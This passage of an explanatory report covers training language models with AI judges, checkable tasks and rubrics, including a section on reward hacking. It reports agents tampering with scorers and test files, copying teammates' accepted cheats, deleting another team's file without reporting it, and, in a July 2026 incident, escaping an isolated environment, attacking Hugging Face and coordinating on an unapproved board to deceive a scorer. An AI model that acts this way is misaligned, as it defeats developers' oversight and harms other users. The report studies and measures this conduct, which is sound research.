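A separate comparison, in which the policy and judge each had 4 billion parameters, shows what went wrong. Its ratings come from a different tournament, so they are not comparable with those behind the table. With the reasoning judge, the policy's gold rating peaked at 803 around step 320 and fell to 501 by step 460. On the gold judge's ratings, the earlier policy would beat the later one about 85% of the time. Over the same steps, the policy's rating from its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972. With the direct judge, the gold rating peaked at 961. A policy whose reasoning judge had received no training had a gold rating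 of 542 by step 460, compared with 501 for the policy with the trained reasoning judge.

Stopping the judge's training early also helped. The team saved copies of the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge as it trained and used each to train a policy. The copy from step 250 produced a better policy than the copy from step 300, even though it was less accurate (79.2% versus 82.3%).

Raychev and colleagues do not know why. One possibility is that the training rewarded only the verdict, so a judge could learn reasoning that leads to the right choice on human-written stories but not on the policy's stranger ones. Another is that the gold judge favours judges like itself, since it also answers directly and comes from the same family of models. Under a different AI judge, the direct judges' policies had no clear overall advantage.

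In the study, enlarging the direct judge from 4 to 14 billion parameters while keeping the policy at 4 billion raised the policy's best gold rating from 1,488 to 1,719. Across all the settings, doubling the size of a direct judge was associated with a gain of about 136 points, and doubling a reasoning judge with about 116. The number of human votes stayed the same, so computing did replace labels here. But the gains are in the gold judge's ratings, and only people can tell whether readers would enjoy the stories more.

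### Tasks with checkable answers

For some tasks, developers can score a model's output without a human or model judge. They can check its answer to a mathematics problem against the known correct one, or run its code against tests. Developers call training on such tasks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

The policy makes several attempts at each task, say 16, and software gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0. In GRPO, the software then subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, and training makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely. The policy learns nothing from a task if every attempt gets the same reward.

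| Policy's chance of passing | Chance that 16 attempts all get the same reward |
|---|---|
| 1% | 85% |
| 10% | 19% |
| 50% | Almost 0% |
| 90% | 19% |
| 99% | 85% |

Tasks therefore eventually become less useful as the policy improves. A task that the policy passes half the time is ideal, but once the policy passes it 99% of the time, most of the computation used on it is wasted. The developer then needs harder tasks, which someone has to write or find.

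Zhu and Kang estimated the human cost of producing training items for two projects that had published their computing costs and dataset sizes: MiniMax-M1, a general reasoning model, and SkyRL-SQL, which turns questions into database queries. They assumed that a person would charge $100 per item. The last row of the table gives the price per item at which data and computing would have cost the same.

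| | MiniMax-M1 | SkyRL-SQL |
|---|---|---|
| Training items | 140,000 | 600 |
| Data at $100 an item | $14 million | $60,000 |
| Computing | $500,000 | $360 |
| Data cost ÷ computing cost | 28 | 167 |
| Break-even price per item | $3.57 | $0.60 |

Zhu and Kang note that even if their estimates of data costs are ten times too high, data would still cost about 3 times as much as computing in one case and 17 times in the other. But both ratios depend on the assumed $100, which neither project is known to have paid. MiniMax's dataset included logic puzzles, which software can generate by the thousand, with solutions. The estimate is better read as the price of replacing such a dataset with new human work. The computing figures also exclude the cost of pretraining the models that both projects started from.

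For agents, $100 may be too low. An agent needs a training environment, such as a copy of an online shop or a company's code, with tasks to do and tests to check whether it has done them. In January 2026, Epoch AI reported typical prices of $200 to $2,000 per task, based on interviews with people in the business. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders were discussing spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At $1,000 per task, a dataset as large as MiniMax's would cost $140 million.

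A task still has one advantage over a comparison, which is that the human work behind it can be reused. A comparison only ranks one pair of answers. If its test is right, a $1,000 task can score 16 attempts on each of 40 visits during training, or 640 attempts at about $1.56 each, and other models can use it afterwards.

### When agents cheat on tests

A test is also a proxy. It confirms that an answer has a certain property, such as producing the expected output, but a policy can sometimes achieve this without solving the task. Wang and colleagues note that rewarding only the final result gives the same score to careful deduction and to a lucky guess with made-up reasoning. NIST says developers must design training tasks carefully, or models will learn unintended solutions.

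Hard tasks make this worse because of the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty. The formula raises the probability of every passing attempt by the same factor, so if a cheat passes, training preserves the ratio of cheating to honest success. Suppose the original policy cheats successfully in 1% of its attempts and nearly every attempt passes after training. The less often the original policy succeeded honestly, the larger the share of cheats after training.

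| Honest success before training | Successful cheating before training | Cheating after training |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 5% |
| 1% | 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 91% |

Developers most want a policy to learn from the tasks at the bottom of the table, because it can hardly do them yet. A loophole also does the most damage on these tasks.

There is some direct evidence that this kind of training encourages cheating. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* gave 13 models tasks with available shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or altering the function that measures success. Cheating rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a DeepSeek model trained with reinforcement learning. A comparison of two DeepSeek models is more informative because they were built on the same base, and the one trained mainly by reinforcement learning cheated much more often.

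The broadest recent figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, meeting a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

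| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

In one scenario, a user asked an agent to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. A test that measured only free space would have given the agent the maximum score.

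The margins of error are wide. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its rank among models with similar rates means little, but the difference between 1% and 50% is far too large to be chance. Gray Swan pays for these public tests and sells private ones to AI developers. The results show that low rates are possible, but not how often the models cheated during their own training or how much human work it took to achieve those rates.

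Low rates of cheating under one set of conditions may not hold under others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on six leading models, with 20,111 agents in total. When agents learned that the experimenters would accept any work that passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round. The rate was 94% among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. These agents were not being trained, but developers who have many agents share work during training could face the same problem.

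In a similar incident in July 2026, according to Faisal, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents that should have had no contact exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested two ways to detect agents cheating on programming problems: hiding some of the tests, and having a language model read the agents' work. The agents could easily copy the expected outputs into their programs or edit the test files. Hidden tests added very little to detection, whereas the language model was highly effective in clear cases. The team checked both methods against human review. A developer who uses an AI judge to detect cheating on tests still needs people to check the judge, particularly on unclear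 cases.

### Rubrics for work no program can check

A rubric breaks a judgement into smaller ones. Instead of asking which of two medical answers is better, a developer lists what a good answer must contain and what it must avoid, gives each item a number of points, and has a language model tick the items. For a parent asking about a two-month-old baby with a temperature of 38.5 °C, the list might be:

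| Requirement | Points |
|---|---|
| Tells the parent to get urgent medical care | 10 |
| Asks about other symptoms | 5 |
| Uses plain language | 2 |
| Recommends aspirin | −8 |

The score is the total earned divided by the 17 points available. An answer that sends the parent to hospital in plain words but also recommends aspirin, which can be dangerous for children, gets (10 + 2 − 8)/17, or 24%. In a direct comparison, a hurried labeller might have liked its sensible tone and missed the aspirin.

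Rubrics can take a lot of expert work to write. For OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), a test of medical conversations, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 different criteria for 5,000 conversations, or about ten per conversation. If each conversation took an hour at the rates Mercor quotes for experts, the rubrics would have cost $375,000 to $1 million. A model can then use them to grade any number of new answers to the same questions. HealthBench's model grader agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another.

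Rubrics also work as rewards. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one policy on rubric scores and another on an AI judge's single overall mark for each answer. On HealthBench, the rubric policy scored up to roughly 30% higher in relative terms. A language model wrote the rubrics, so the method needs far less expert time than HealthBench itself did. But the model was given a good reference answer to work from, which people or a stronger model must provide. HealthBench also uses rubrics for scoring, which may favour a policy trained on them.

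An answer can satisfy every item in a rubric and still contain a false statement that no item covers, and a heavily optimised policy will tend to mention everything that might earn a point. The grader is also an AI judge and shares the blind spots of other AI judges, although it answers narrower questions and people can check its answers more quickly. As with tests, experts have to write new items when they see how the policy is exploiting the old ones.

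### Judgements that none of them covers

Some qualities are visible only across many answers, such as the repeated opening line in Raychev and colleagues' stories. A judge scoring a single story on a rubric item for originality would miss the repetition, as would a judge comparing two stories, because the line may be original the first time it appears.

None of the three methods can measure how much people's preferences differ. A model judge has to choose between the short answer about necklaces and the long one, and the weights in a rubric reflect the taste of whoever set them. A developer can write "give a short answer" into the principles, but can learn only from users that 60% of them want one and 40% do not.

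Another gap is what happens after the conversation, such as the harm that Cheng and colleagues traced to flattering advice about quarrels. Researchers could add a rubric item against flattery once they know about this effect, but to discover other effects of this kind, they have to follow people for a while after they take the advice.

Finally, whoever writes a test or rubric must know what a good response looks like. This is easy for a sorting program and possible for a medical question about a fever. It is much harder for a research plan whose value will not be clear for five years, or for a request in which two of the developer's principles conflict in a way nobody foresaw. An AI judge will still give a verdict in such cases, but the developer cannot measure how often it is wrong because there is no agreed answer to compare it with.

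These judgements would probably take fewer labels than ordinary preference training, but each label would cost more because a labeller might have to read twenty stories instead of two, or report back a month later.
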